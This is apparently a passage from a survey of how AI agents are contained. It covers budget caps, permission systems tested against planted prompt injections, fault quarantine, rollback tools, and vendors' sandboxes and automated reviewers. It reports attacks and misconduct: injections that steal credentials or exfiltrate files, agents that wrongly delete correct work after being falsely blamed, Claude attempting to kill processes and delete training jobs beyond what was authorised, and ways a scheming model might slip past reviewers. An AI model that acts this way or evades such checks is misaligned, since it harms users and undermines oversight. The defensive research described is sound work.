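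An even simpler control is to cap an agent's resource use. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes software that counts an agent's steps, outside calls and elapsed time, and stops the agent when it reaches a limit. The software checks between actions, so a single long or expensive call can exceed the limit. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets. It recommends a spending limit at the model or cloud provider, with a separate limit for each agent inside it.

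A cap also has to cover every route to the same harm. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway where someone who uses up the budget for one family of AI models can switch to another. That is convenient for employees, but if a refund cap worked the same way, an agent that reached it could keep issuing refunds through a second payment service.

Many existing caps limit tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, or the cost of running the model. These protect the deployer from a large bill but do little for anyone else, because deleting a database takes few tokens. To limit damage, the shop has to count refunds, deletions or messages sent. Token caps can also reduce how much the agent gets done. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), coding agents solved between 63.0% and 82.4% of their tasks, depending on the cap. Telling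 an agent its budget helped no more than adding a sentence with no useful content.

### Tests in which the model obeys the attacker

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks while reading planted instructions. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it.

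In an ordinary test like this, an attack can fail because the model ignores it or because the limits stop it. To rule out the first cause, Muruaga had the test software insert the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, as if the model had obeyed. This comes closer to measuring q, the chance that containment holds once the agent has gone wrong.

Besides checking the damage budget, Muruaga's system forbids certain combinations of actions, so that an agent with permission to read confidential files and to send external emails cannot do both in one session. It also compares each action with a task description that the user supplies at the start. Muruaga tested the system on 609 pairings of a task with an attack from AgentDojo. It reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. The success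 rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered things such as calendars or scheduled payments.

Eighteen attacks still got through, 14 of them because they used the same kind of action as the user's task. For example, if the user wants a calendar event, the system may not detect that the agent is creating the attacker's event. This weakness matters in the shop, where incorrect refunds look much like correct ones. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action still succeeded. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed one forbidden combination from the list.

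The limits also reduced the share of users' legitimate tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed. That share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. With approvals, the loss was 13 points on chat tasks and zero on travel tasks. If a shop with 1,000 customer chats a day lost 8.6 points, its staff would have to help 86 more customers each day. This loss counts toward the burden B in the Hand test.

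None of this gives a reliable figure for q. The 544 thefts all tested the same few rules, so they are more like one test repeated many times than 544 independent ones. Most of the attacks were also fixed in advance, although Muruaga wrote 24 for an opponent with full knowledge of the system. The system blocked 23 of these, and the other succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in the next. Laboratory tasks also have no impatient staff or customers, so they cannot show how often a company would loosen a rule that repeatedly interfered with work.

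### Stopping a fault that has already spread

Permissions do not stop agents from believing each other's mistakes. *Airlock* describes a system for containing such mistakes. It records which agents have read which outputs, and when an alert identifies a faulty output, it follows the record forward to find everything affected.

Airlock can then respond in two ways. Full quarantine pauses every affected agent and blocks its outgoing actions. The "optimized cut" looks for the least disruptive set of blocks that keeps the affected agents from reaching the actions the operator wants to protect. It considers only blocks that can take effect in time. Because the agents keep working meanwhile, Airlock can block more than necessary at first, and it lifts the extra blocks only after every machine involved has confirmed its instructions.

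The main experiment used seven-agent workflows. The researchers planted a fault in each run and triggered the same alert for every method they compared. They used scripted programs instead of language models so that each method faced the same events. A run counted as clean if no affected action of a protected kind went through after the alert. Kept work is the share of healthy work at risk that finished without being redone.

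| Response to the alert | Clean runs, out of 54 | Kept work (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output at its source | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Block every protected action | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 54 | 100% |

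Acting only on the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. In a separate set of ten runs where the fault spread very quickly, full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the cut kept all of it. The researchers had predicted that, with misbehaving agents, the cut would contain more faults than a simpler method that traced and blocked affected outputs, but both methods contained the faults in all 12 relevant runs.

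Another 161 runs used real language models to prepare meeting rooms from a shared calendar. Whenever a booking was corrupted, the model that read it accepted it. With either Airlock response, no wrong lamp command or announcement went through after the alert. When the fault was in the main planner, quarantine stopped an assistant from answering questions about the schedule, while the cut let it answer five out of six correctly.

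Keeping an agent running can be a mistake, though. In the lamp scenario described earlier, the cut left the assistant able to reply. When the alert came after the assistant had stored a corrupted schedule in its memory, it gave about 33 tainted answers per run and no correct ones, whereas quarantine let no tainted answers through. The researchers had not classed answers as something to protect. A shop that made the same choice might block wrong refunds while its agent kept promising them to customers.

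These results also depend on a good alarm. In the main comparison, the alert came within seconds and identified the true source of the fault, whereas the shop's staff in the earlier example noticed only after eight hours. When the alert identified only a symptom, the cut was clean in nine of 12 runs. The failures came from a fault in the top-level plan that had also reached other branches. Airlock also performed poorly at scale. In a stress test with 63 agents, its central record typically fell 30 to 90 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs was clean. Airlock is also not meant for agents that adapt to evade its controls.

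### Gates on irreversible actions

A gate blocks certain actions until the agent meets a condition. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested gates on agents facing a false accusation. In each of their 365 tasks, the agent at some point has correct, finished work. It is then told, in a message or a project file, that this work caused a later problem. The workspace contains evidence supporting the work, but the facts that would settle the matter are on a system the agent cannot reach. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for more information.

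In one task, a manager blames a website's certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

To measure harm, Mao and colleagues replayed a fixed list of later events on whatever the agent left behind. In the certificate task, the events were 60 attempts to connect to the website. Three of their measures matter most here:

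- The damage rate is the share of runs in which at least one event failed.
- Average harm is the share of events that failed, averaged over all runs.
- The false-confession score records how far the agent accepted the blame. Another AI model gave each run 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is the average times 100. Its labels for this and for the agent's use of evidence matched those of human experts in 85% to 88% of the runs they checked.

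They then tried three remedies on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four agent programs. The evidence rule was an instruction to present new, checkable evidence before deleting or reversing verified work. The plain gate was software that blocked these actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The live-signal gate did the same, but only when the recent conversation looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence.

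| Measure | No remedy | Evidence rule | Plain gate | Live-signal gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage rate | 41.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Average harm | 34.4% | 11.4% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| False-confession score | 37.6 | 16.3 | 21.6 | 17.1 |

The instruction did almost as well as the gates, which is some evidence against the view that limits belong outside the model. But these agents had misjudged how to respond to a complaint, and a clear instruction can correct a misjudgement. It would probably do much less to stop an agent whose goal required the deletion. The plain gate has some advantage here because it can still prevent damage after the agent has accepted the blame. Agents confessed more under it than under the evidence rule, yet did slightly less damage. An agent can still get through either gate by citing evidence that looks good enough.

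The difference between the two gates is small enough to be due to chance. The live-signal gate should interrupt less often, but it relies on a detector that can recognise a false confession. The shop would have to build a detector that worked on its own agent's conversations.

The experiment does not measure how many useful repairs the gates would hold up. Every accusation in it is false, so a gate that blocked all repairs would get a perfect score for preventing damage. Mao and colleagues leave justified accusations to future tests. Suppose the shop's agent receives 100 complaints about its past work, of which 20 are false. At the rates in the table, the live-signal gate would cut the cases in which the agent damages correct work from about eight to about two. If the gate also held up half of the 80 justified repairs, 40 real faults would last longer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on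 how quickly a person could review the held repairs and how easily the shop could have undone the damage in the six cases the gate prevents.

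## Experiments on undoing what an agent has done

Even a well-contained agent can do some damage, and the final loss depends on how much of it somebody can undo. This share is u in the severity formula. Recent undo systems can restore files and databases reliably and with little overhead. They can do little about a payment once it has reached a bank, and they cannot undo the disclosure of a secret to a stranger.

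### One mistake and three kinds of repair

Suppose a customer called Berg asks to return a jacket to the online shop, and the agent confuses her with another customer, Bergman. It records in its memory that Bergman returned the jacket, marks Bergman's order as returned and pays Bergman $50. It also emails Bergman a confirmation containing Berg's home address. Repairing this takes three separate operations.

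Restoring the agent's memory removes the false note but changes nothing outside the agent. The agent then stops treating Bergman as the person who returned something.

Reversing the workflow means undoing the agent's steps inside the shop's own systems until the records agree again. For example, an agent that stops halfway through a return may have added a jacket to the stock list even though nobody has sent it back.

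Reversing an effect on the outside world depends on other people. As a compensating action, the shop can charge Bergman's card $50, but the charge may fail. It can also ask Bergman to delete the email, but she may still remember the address.

| Operation | Order wrongly marked as returned | $50 paid to the wrong person | Address emailed to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the agent's memory | No effect | No effect | No effect |
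| Reverse the workflow | Restores the order | Works only if the payment is still waiting | Works only if the email is still waiting |
| Act on the outside world | Not needed | A new charge may recover the money | Nothing recalls it |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring only the agent's memory would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

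They also estimated how often restoring the agent's own state would be enough. The AI model Claude read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and classified each one. Restoring the state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. In most of the runs, the agents were trying to answer questions. Agents that move money would probably have more effects that such a restore wouldn't undo.

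### Saving the old state or recording a reverse action

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEx* for building undo into agent software. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would produce it, so people could let the agent act and check afterwards. This is only safe if people can reverse a bad result, and GoEx offered two ways to do so.

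Versioning keeps the old state. With a database, it works like this:

1. The software opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database treats as provisional.
2. The agent makes its changes inside the transaction.
3. A person looks at the result.
4. The software makes all the changes permanent or discards them all.

This gives a reliable undo, but other users may have to wait while the transaction is open.

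Reversal lets an agent's changes take effect at once and keeps an instruction for undoing them. In GoEx, the language model writes that instruction. GoEx then tries the action and its reverse on a small mock database to see whether they cancel out. The model also writes this test, so the same misunderstanding could spoil both the instruction and the test. For online services, GoEx keeps a list of reverse actions that have worked before, and developers who need a guarantee can write the list themselves. Even obvious pairs need care, since deleting Slack messages reverses sending them only if the software deletes the right number.

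Nobody can unsend an email once a short time has passed, so GoEx could only withhold permission to send one. Patil and colleagues presented GoEx as a design and did not measure how often its undo feature worked.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, use both methods together. Suppose the shop's agent is correcting addresses in the database and writing a report of its changes on its own machine. Planarian protects both as follows:

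1. Between the agent's actions, it freezes the sandbox and takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the files and running programs. It also notes its place in a log of requests to outside services.
2. When the agent sends a database request, a program between the agent and the database adds two steps. One saves the rows that are about to change, and the other records which rows did change. The database carries out all three steps or none.
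3. If the program cannot make a request reversible, it refuses the request.
4. To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox, reverses the database requests from newest to oldest, and then restores the files and programs.

The order in step 4 matters because later changes may depend on earlier ones. After the rollback, the report is consistent with the database. An ordinary sandbox snapshot would have restored the report but left the database changed.

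Step 3 also makes Planarian a form of containment. The prototype can reverse only database requests. Under the same rule, the shop's agent could not issue refunds until someone wrote a compensating action for them.

Other users also change a shop's database, which makes any rollback harder. Suppose the agent corrupts 300 addresses at 1 a.m. and staff notice at 9 a.m. If the shop takes 50 orders an hour, restoring the whole database to its 1 a.m. state would erase the 400 orders placed since then. Reversing only the agent's requests would keep those orders. But if Bergman had corrected her own address at 8 a.m., restoring her saved row would overwrite her correction.

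Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on. That is reasonable for a private test database but not for a shop's database. Before undoing the agent's changes, the shop would have to check whether each row still holds what the agent wrote, and send any rows that don't to an employee.

### Holding actions back until a check

If nobody can reverse an effect, the shop has to catch it before it happens. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, do this by treating a whole task as provisional:

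1. The agent changes files in a shadow copy, which its own later steps can read but nobody else can.
2. Messages, payments and other outside actions go into an outbox instead of taking effect.
3. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce later ones.
4. Before anything becomes final, Cordon checks the shadow copy, the outbox and this record together against the company's rules.
5. If they pass, it makes the file changes real and releases the actions. If they fail, it discards both.

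Checking a whole task can reveal harm that isn't visible in any single step. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a Slack message. Each step is routine, but together they could post the key in a chat channel. In the jacket example, the record would show that an address from Berg's file was about to go to Bergman. Cordon would stop the email if the shop had written a rule against that.

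Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. An unprotected agent carried out all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as sandbox rules and output filters, stopped 14 in time and detected another five only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers had built the workflows around five kinds of risk that its rules cover. The result shows that the mechanism works, but it is little evidence of how Cordon would handle harms outside those rules.

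When an approver accepted every risky action, the average task took 23% longer (31.4 seconds instead of 25.6). When the approver rejected them, tasks took 7.5% less time because many ended early. On ordinary tasks from *τ-bench* and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

The shop's 24-hour wait on refunds is a simple form of staging. Staging suits refunds and bulk emails better than live chat, where customers expect immediate replies. Once Cordon has released an action, it can only keep a record to help somebody compensate for that action.

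### What the recovery tests measured

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent itself decide to go back. The software saves the agent's conversation and files at each step. An agent that thinks it is stuck chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the conversation and files from that point and adds the note.

| System | Test | Recovery | Cost |
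|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 15 trials of five scripted failures | All 15 could resume | 4 milliseconds for a typical rollback |
| Planarian | 9 administration, 16 software-building and 50 database tasks | No recovery rate reported | 1% to 3% more time |
| AgentRewind | 50 runs that had already failed | 30% rescued, against 8% when the agent carried on without rewinding | No time or storage figure reported |

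Cordon's recovery rate measures how often work could continue from a restored workspace, while AgentRewind's measures how often the agent finished a previously failed task after restoration. Limiting damage depends mainly on the restoration itself, so AgentRewind's 30% is less discouraging than it looks.

An incomplete restore can be easy to miss. Git, which programmers use to track versions of files, was also tested in the Cordon experiment. Restoring only the tracked files typically left 73 unwanted differences, and none of the 15 trials could resume. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 trials but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. Deployers therefore need to test their restores by running something afterwards.

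Planarian keeps overhead to 1% to 3% by copying only what has changed since the last snapshot and doing much of the copying while the model is writing its next request. Copying everything each time added 20% to the administration tasks and 59% to the software-building tasks. With overhead as low as Planarian's, few deployers could argue that the burden of taking snapshots, B in the Hand test, is too great.

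Rolling back mistakes also helped agents complete more work. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it could only carry on, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. In one task, a smaller model had to repair a software library without altering six deliberately broken test files, but it ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote all six. An agent that carried on could not recreate them exactly, and one that started over kept failing other requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the mistake and kept its repairs. The higher success rate gives deployers a commercial reason to adopt rollback, but they mostly lack one for adopting limits that hinder agents' work.

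Zhuang and colleagues also tried a monitor that reviewed every action before it ran, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 34.1%. This supports GoEx's argument for checking actions after they run, at least on tasks where the software can restore everything that matters.

Restoring only some of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the software rewound the agent's conversation but left the files as they were, success fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never rewound. This is probably because the agent had no record of its changes but still had to work among them. When the software restored both but discarded the note, success was 51.2%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a restored agent often follows the same bad plan again.

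*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that AgentRewind relies mainly on the agent to start the recovery. This is a serious weakness in a safety measure, because an agent with a bad goal has no reason to undo its own work, and even a well-meaning agent may not notice the need. In the experiment, the agent learned from hidden checks which requirement it had failed first, but a shop has no such checker. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 failed runs that Claude classified, but no response removed the error. A person or a separate program must therefore be able to start the rollback, as Planarian allows.

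The note could also help an agent search for gaps in its containment, because it lists what has already failed. The shop should keep its own count of blocked attempts, and that count should not be rolled back with the agent.

### When a restore causes new harm

A restore can make an agent repeat a payment:

1. At 10:00 the shop saves a snapshot of the agent.
2. At 10:05 the agent refunds $50, and the payment service sends the money.
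3. At 10:10 the agent's program crashes, and the shop restores the 10:00 snapshot.
4. The agent has no memory of the refund, finds an open return and pays another $50.

Ordinary software prevents duplicate payments by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the payment service can ignore a second request with the same key. Wang and colleagues explain that this may fail with agents because the model rewrites the request from scratch, and the new version may not match the old key. The shop's own software could solve the problem by building the key from the order and item numbers, which stay the same.

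A restore can also bring back authority that the agent has used up or lost. Suppose a manager approves a single $400 refund and the agent issues it. If the shop then restores an earlier snapshot, the approval looks unused. A snapshot might also contain a refund token that the shop withdrew after an alarm. If the snapshot includes the running total for the damage budget described in the previous section, each restore would also give the agent its budget back. The payment server should therefore keep the list of used and withdrawn permissions, so that restoring the agent does not change it.

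*ACRFence* (2026) treats both problems as possible attacks. An outsider who could trigger a restore at the right moment might get the same refund twice. Its defence logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details such as timestamps and concentrating on things like the amount and the recipient. There are three possible responses:

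- If the request matches an earlier one, the software returns the old result without acting again.
- If the request differs, for example in its recipient, the software blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a separate branch of work.
- If the request would reuse a spent credential, the software warns the agent before it tries.

The comparison depends on the model's judgement. A customer who returns two identical jackets from one order is owed two identical refunds, and the model might mistake the second for a repeat.

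*Resume Means Resume* (2026) treats the same failures as a software quality problem. It gives a machine-checked definition of what saving, pausing and resuming an agent should do, tests five agent frameworks and three storage systems against it, and provides a fix. It describes the evidence in ACRFence as a proof of concept and a survey of reported software issues. That evidence is enough to justify guarding against repeated payments but doesn't show how often they happen.

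### Copies, summaries and other agents' memories

By the time the shop notices the mistake about the jacket, the agent may have included the false note in a summary of the day's returns, and the purchasing agent may have read that summary and reduced its next order. Correcting Bergman's record changes neither the summary nor the order.

The problem grows when agents keep memories for weeks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. An old summary can also override newer evidence because the agent's search retrieves it more readily. Deleting the original may therefore not change what the agent does next.

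*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that recovery is harder to prove than an attack, because one successful attempt proves that an attack works, while proving recovery requires checking every place from which false information could influence an agent again. The survey found little evidence on repairing derived copies of that information, or on whether an error comes back once the agent resumes learning.

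To make such a repair, the shop needs a record of what each agent read and what it wrote afterwards. Cordon keeps one within a task, and Airlock, described in the previous section, keeps one across agents. The shop could use these records to find everything that came from the false note, then rebuild the affected summaries from clean sources. Rebuilding a summary is safer than deleting the wrong sentence, because the error may have shaped the rest.

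Recovery may require rebuilding much of the agent's work. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after another 67% of the run. Anything the agent wrote in between is suspect, and a snapshot from shortly before the failure would already contain the error.

### Backups outside the failure domain

None of this helps if the failure also destroys the means of recovery. Agents have deleted real databases along with backups in the same failure domain.

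Suppose losing the shop's database would cost $500,000, and restoring a backup would reduce the loss to $20,000. If half of the incidents that destroy the database also destroy the backup, the average loss is $260,000. A backup that eliminated the loss when restored would lower the average only to $250,000 if half of the incidents still destroyed it. Putting the existing backup out of the agent's reach would lower the average to $20,000.

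Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test while relying on a credential that would also let a thief destroy the recovery path. The shop might successfully restore its database every month using an administrator's password that can also delete the backups. If the agent can find that password in a file, the successful restores don't show that the backups are safe. A better test would also try to delete the backups with every credential the agent can reach.

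The undo systems in the experiments may fail along with the data they protect. Planarian saves old rows in the same transaction that changes them, so the saved copies are presumably in the same database. AgentRewind keeps its file history outside the agent's workspace, but an agent running directly on the machine might still reach it. Both are useful for reversing mistakes that their software has recorded, but the shop also needs a backup under a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot open.

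### Who else could provide rollback

Rollback is still uncommon in research on agents. In a June 2026 survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and other stored state, Ding and colleagues found more research on building up and retrieving that state than on governing or recovering it, and they called rollback "the rarest capability". They do not claim that the survey is exhaustive. AgentRewind and Planarian came later, and along with Cordon they provide some measurements of recovery and its overhead, though mostly for files and databases.

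No single deployer can solve the harder cases, because a shop that deploys an agent, for example, does not control the bank or the email provider. Those services would have to offer rollback as shared infrastructure. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. They could extend this to agents by adding a standard way to request a reversal and rules for deciding who is entitled to one. Two companies might agree to cancel a sale between their agents if an independent monitor found that one agent had hijacked the other. The operator of a messaging system could withdraw a message that hijacks every agent that reads it, before it spreads further.

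Some businesses would resist rollback, since sellers cannot plan their stock without knowing which sales are final. Governments might then have to require it, much as US law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

Easy rollback could also make users monitor their agents less and give developers less reason to build in oversight. Suppose the shop's agent issues 40 wrong refunds of $50 a month, and monitoring that costs $500 would prevent them all. Without rollback, the shop could lose $2,000, so monitoring is worthwhile. If the bank recovers 90% of the money without charging the shop, the shop loses only $200 and has no reason to monitor. But if each reversal costs the bank $20 to process, the bank spends $800 a month on the shop's mistakes, and the combined loss is $1,000, twice the cost of monitoring. If the bank charged the shop $20 for each reversal, the shop would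 bear the whole $1,000 and monitoring would be worthwhile again. An insurance premium or a deductible could have a similar effect.

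## What companies report from their own products

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published partial accounts of how they contain the agents they sell. Anthropic's, from May 2026, is the fullest and covers three products and several failures. The accounts draw on products with impatient users, who were absent from the laboratory tests. But each company chooses what to publish, and none discloses how often its agents do harm.

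### Three boundaries for three kinds of user

Anthropic's chat assistant, claude.ai, can write and run code in a temporary container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. The agent can damage little beyond that session's files unless it breaks out or the user connects it to outside services. The isolation also makes the agent less useful, because it cannot open files on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions.

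Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the developer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Inside it, the agent can change files in the project folder without asking but has no network access by default. It can still ruin the project folder and anything else the user lets it touch. Users also have to understand the commands they approve, because one careless approval can let a command run outside the sandbox.

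Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic did not think they should have to judge the agent's commands. The agent runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent can reach only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. A misbehaving agent could destroy everything in those folders unless the user has made them read-only or forbidden deletion. Connecting the agent to other services also extends its reach.

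| Product | What a misbehaving agent could damage | Main cost of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Files in the temporary container | No lasting workspace or access to the user's files |
| Claude Code | The project folder, and whatever the user approves outside it | The user must understand commands |
| Claude Cowork | The folders the user shares | Slower start, and security staff cannot see inside |

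The virtual machine also made Cowork less reliable. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside it, so nothing worked if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside, so that only the code the agent executes runs in the virtual machine. The agent can now help the user fix a failed start, and Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits what that code can reach.

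Security staff complained instead that the virtual machine isolating the agent also shuts out the monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs afterwards, but they cannot watch it live in the same way. In the severity formula, the virtual machine reduces R, the value within the agent's reach, but may increase T, the time before somebody stops it.

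Michael and Roesner tried out Cowork and four other commercial agents in May and June 2026. Under least privilege, access should end when the task does, but they could find no way within the Cowork app to withdraw a session's access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, and reopening an old one restored it.

### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code originally relied on users to stop harmful actions, but within weeks they were paying less attention. Anthropic's usage records showed that users approved about 93% of requests. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

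A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves an even larger share. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer accepted 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, but refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task.

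An experiment that Anthropic ran through a research vendor gives better evidence. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode missed.

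The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for auto mode. Even so, developers would have to be several times more careful with their own code to match the automated reviewer. The testers also did worse in long sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

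That decline is a reason to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic reports that the Claude Code sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, though it gives no method for the figure, which measures interruptions and not harm. The benefit of fewer requests is also limited, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they were freshest.

People seem to examine some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Plans may be easier to understand than commands, although users might also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

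Frequent permission requests also lead users to remove the boundary. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the sandbox's protection. Adding an approval step may therefore allow more damage than a looser sandbox that people would leave on.

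### How much an automated reviewer catches

Anthropic says that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the figure comes from 52 real cases that Anthropic employees had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards. Auto mode's reviewer missed about nine of them (17%).

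With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune part of the reviewer, so it may score better on them than it would on new ones.

Anthropic could have caught more of these actions if it had accepted more interruptions. In auto mode, a fast model flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reviews it.

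| Version of the reviewer | Overeager actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

Across 1,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces wrongful blocks from 85 to four. But it more than doubles the number of harmful actions that get through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

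In auto mode, the AI model that reviews the agent's proposed actions sees those actions and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for approval, and an instruction planted in a file or web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly, even if it fools the agent. Both auto mode and OpenAI's reviewer also stop the agent after repeated refusals, which makes it harder for an agent to keep trying variations until one is approved.

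### Why Anthropic does not rely on the model alone

Training, instructions and automated reviewers affect what an agent is likely to do, but they cannot make a harmful action impossible. On a benchmark of planted instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. A deployer that handles thousands of documents from strangers has to plan for the higher rate.

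In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's security tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included stealing the employee's credentials. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times. Claude's safeguards are meant to catch actions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the theft, because they apply no matter who gives the instructions.

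OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer should not be considered a guarantee of security or protection against a scheming model. Such a model might make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

Despite this argument, Anthropic now relies more on automated review. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, but also as a substitute where no sandbox is available. In one internal case, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and to delete training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode blocked the commands. If Claude had the permissions to run them, the training jobs' main protection may have been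 auto mode, which misses roughly one overeager action in six. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Which parts of the boundary failed

Anthropic found that the parts of its boundaries it had written itself failed, while the standard parts, such as the software that runs virtual machines, held up, having survived years of attacks. One of the parts that failed was a custom program that decided which internet addresses Cowork could contact. In three other cases, Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement.

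These cases are few, and researchers looking for flaws may pay more attention to new code. But the explanation is plausible and also applies to most of the experimental systems in the earlier sections. *Concordat*'s early budget bug was the same kind of mistake. This gives the online shop another reason to prefer its payment company's refund limit to one it writes itself.

The custom program failed because its list of permitted addresses included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact to work. An outside researcher showed that a hijacked agent could use that connection to send a user's files to somebody else's account. The program checked the data's destination and correctly found that it was allowed.

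Anthropic now treats permission to contact a destination as permission to use every function available there. If the shop's agent can contact a payment service, it might also be able to issue refunds, pay new accounts and change the shop's own bank details. The shop should therefore limit which functions the agent can use and on whose account. Anthropic applied this principle in its fix to Cowork, whose connection now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

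### How Codex and Google's agents compare

OpenAI's Codex uses much the same boundaries as Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a local copy of Codex can normally write only to its workspace and has no network access. In the version OpenAI hosts, secrets and the network are available while the environment is being set up, but OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts and gives the agent network access only if the user enables it.

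Codex also bases its recommended level of access on how easily the user could undo the agent's work. It recommends letting the agent edit a folder that is under version control, with a tool such as Git, and read-only access otherwise. Inside the default sandbox, the agent cannot write to the folder that holds Git's version history, so an agent that damages the current files cannot also erase the earlier versions. This keeps the means of recovery outside the part of the system that a failure can damage, as Jarmak recommends for backups. It doesn't protect work that hasn't been saved to the history, and OpenAI advises users to save to it often.

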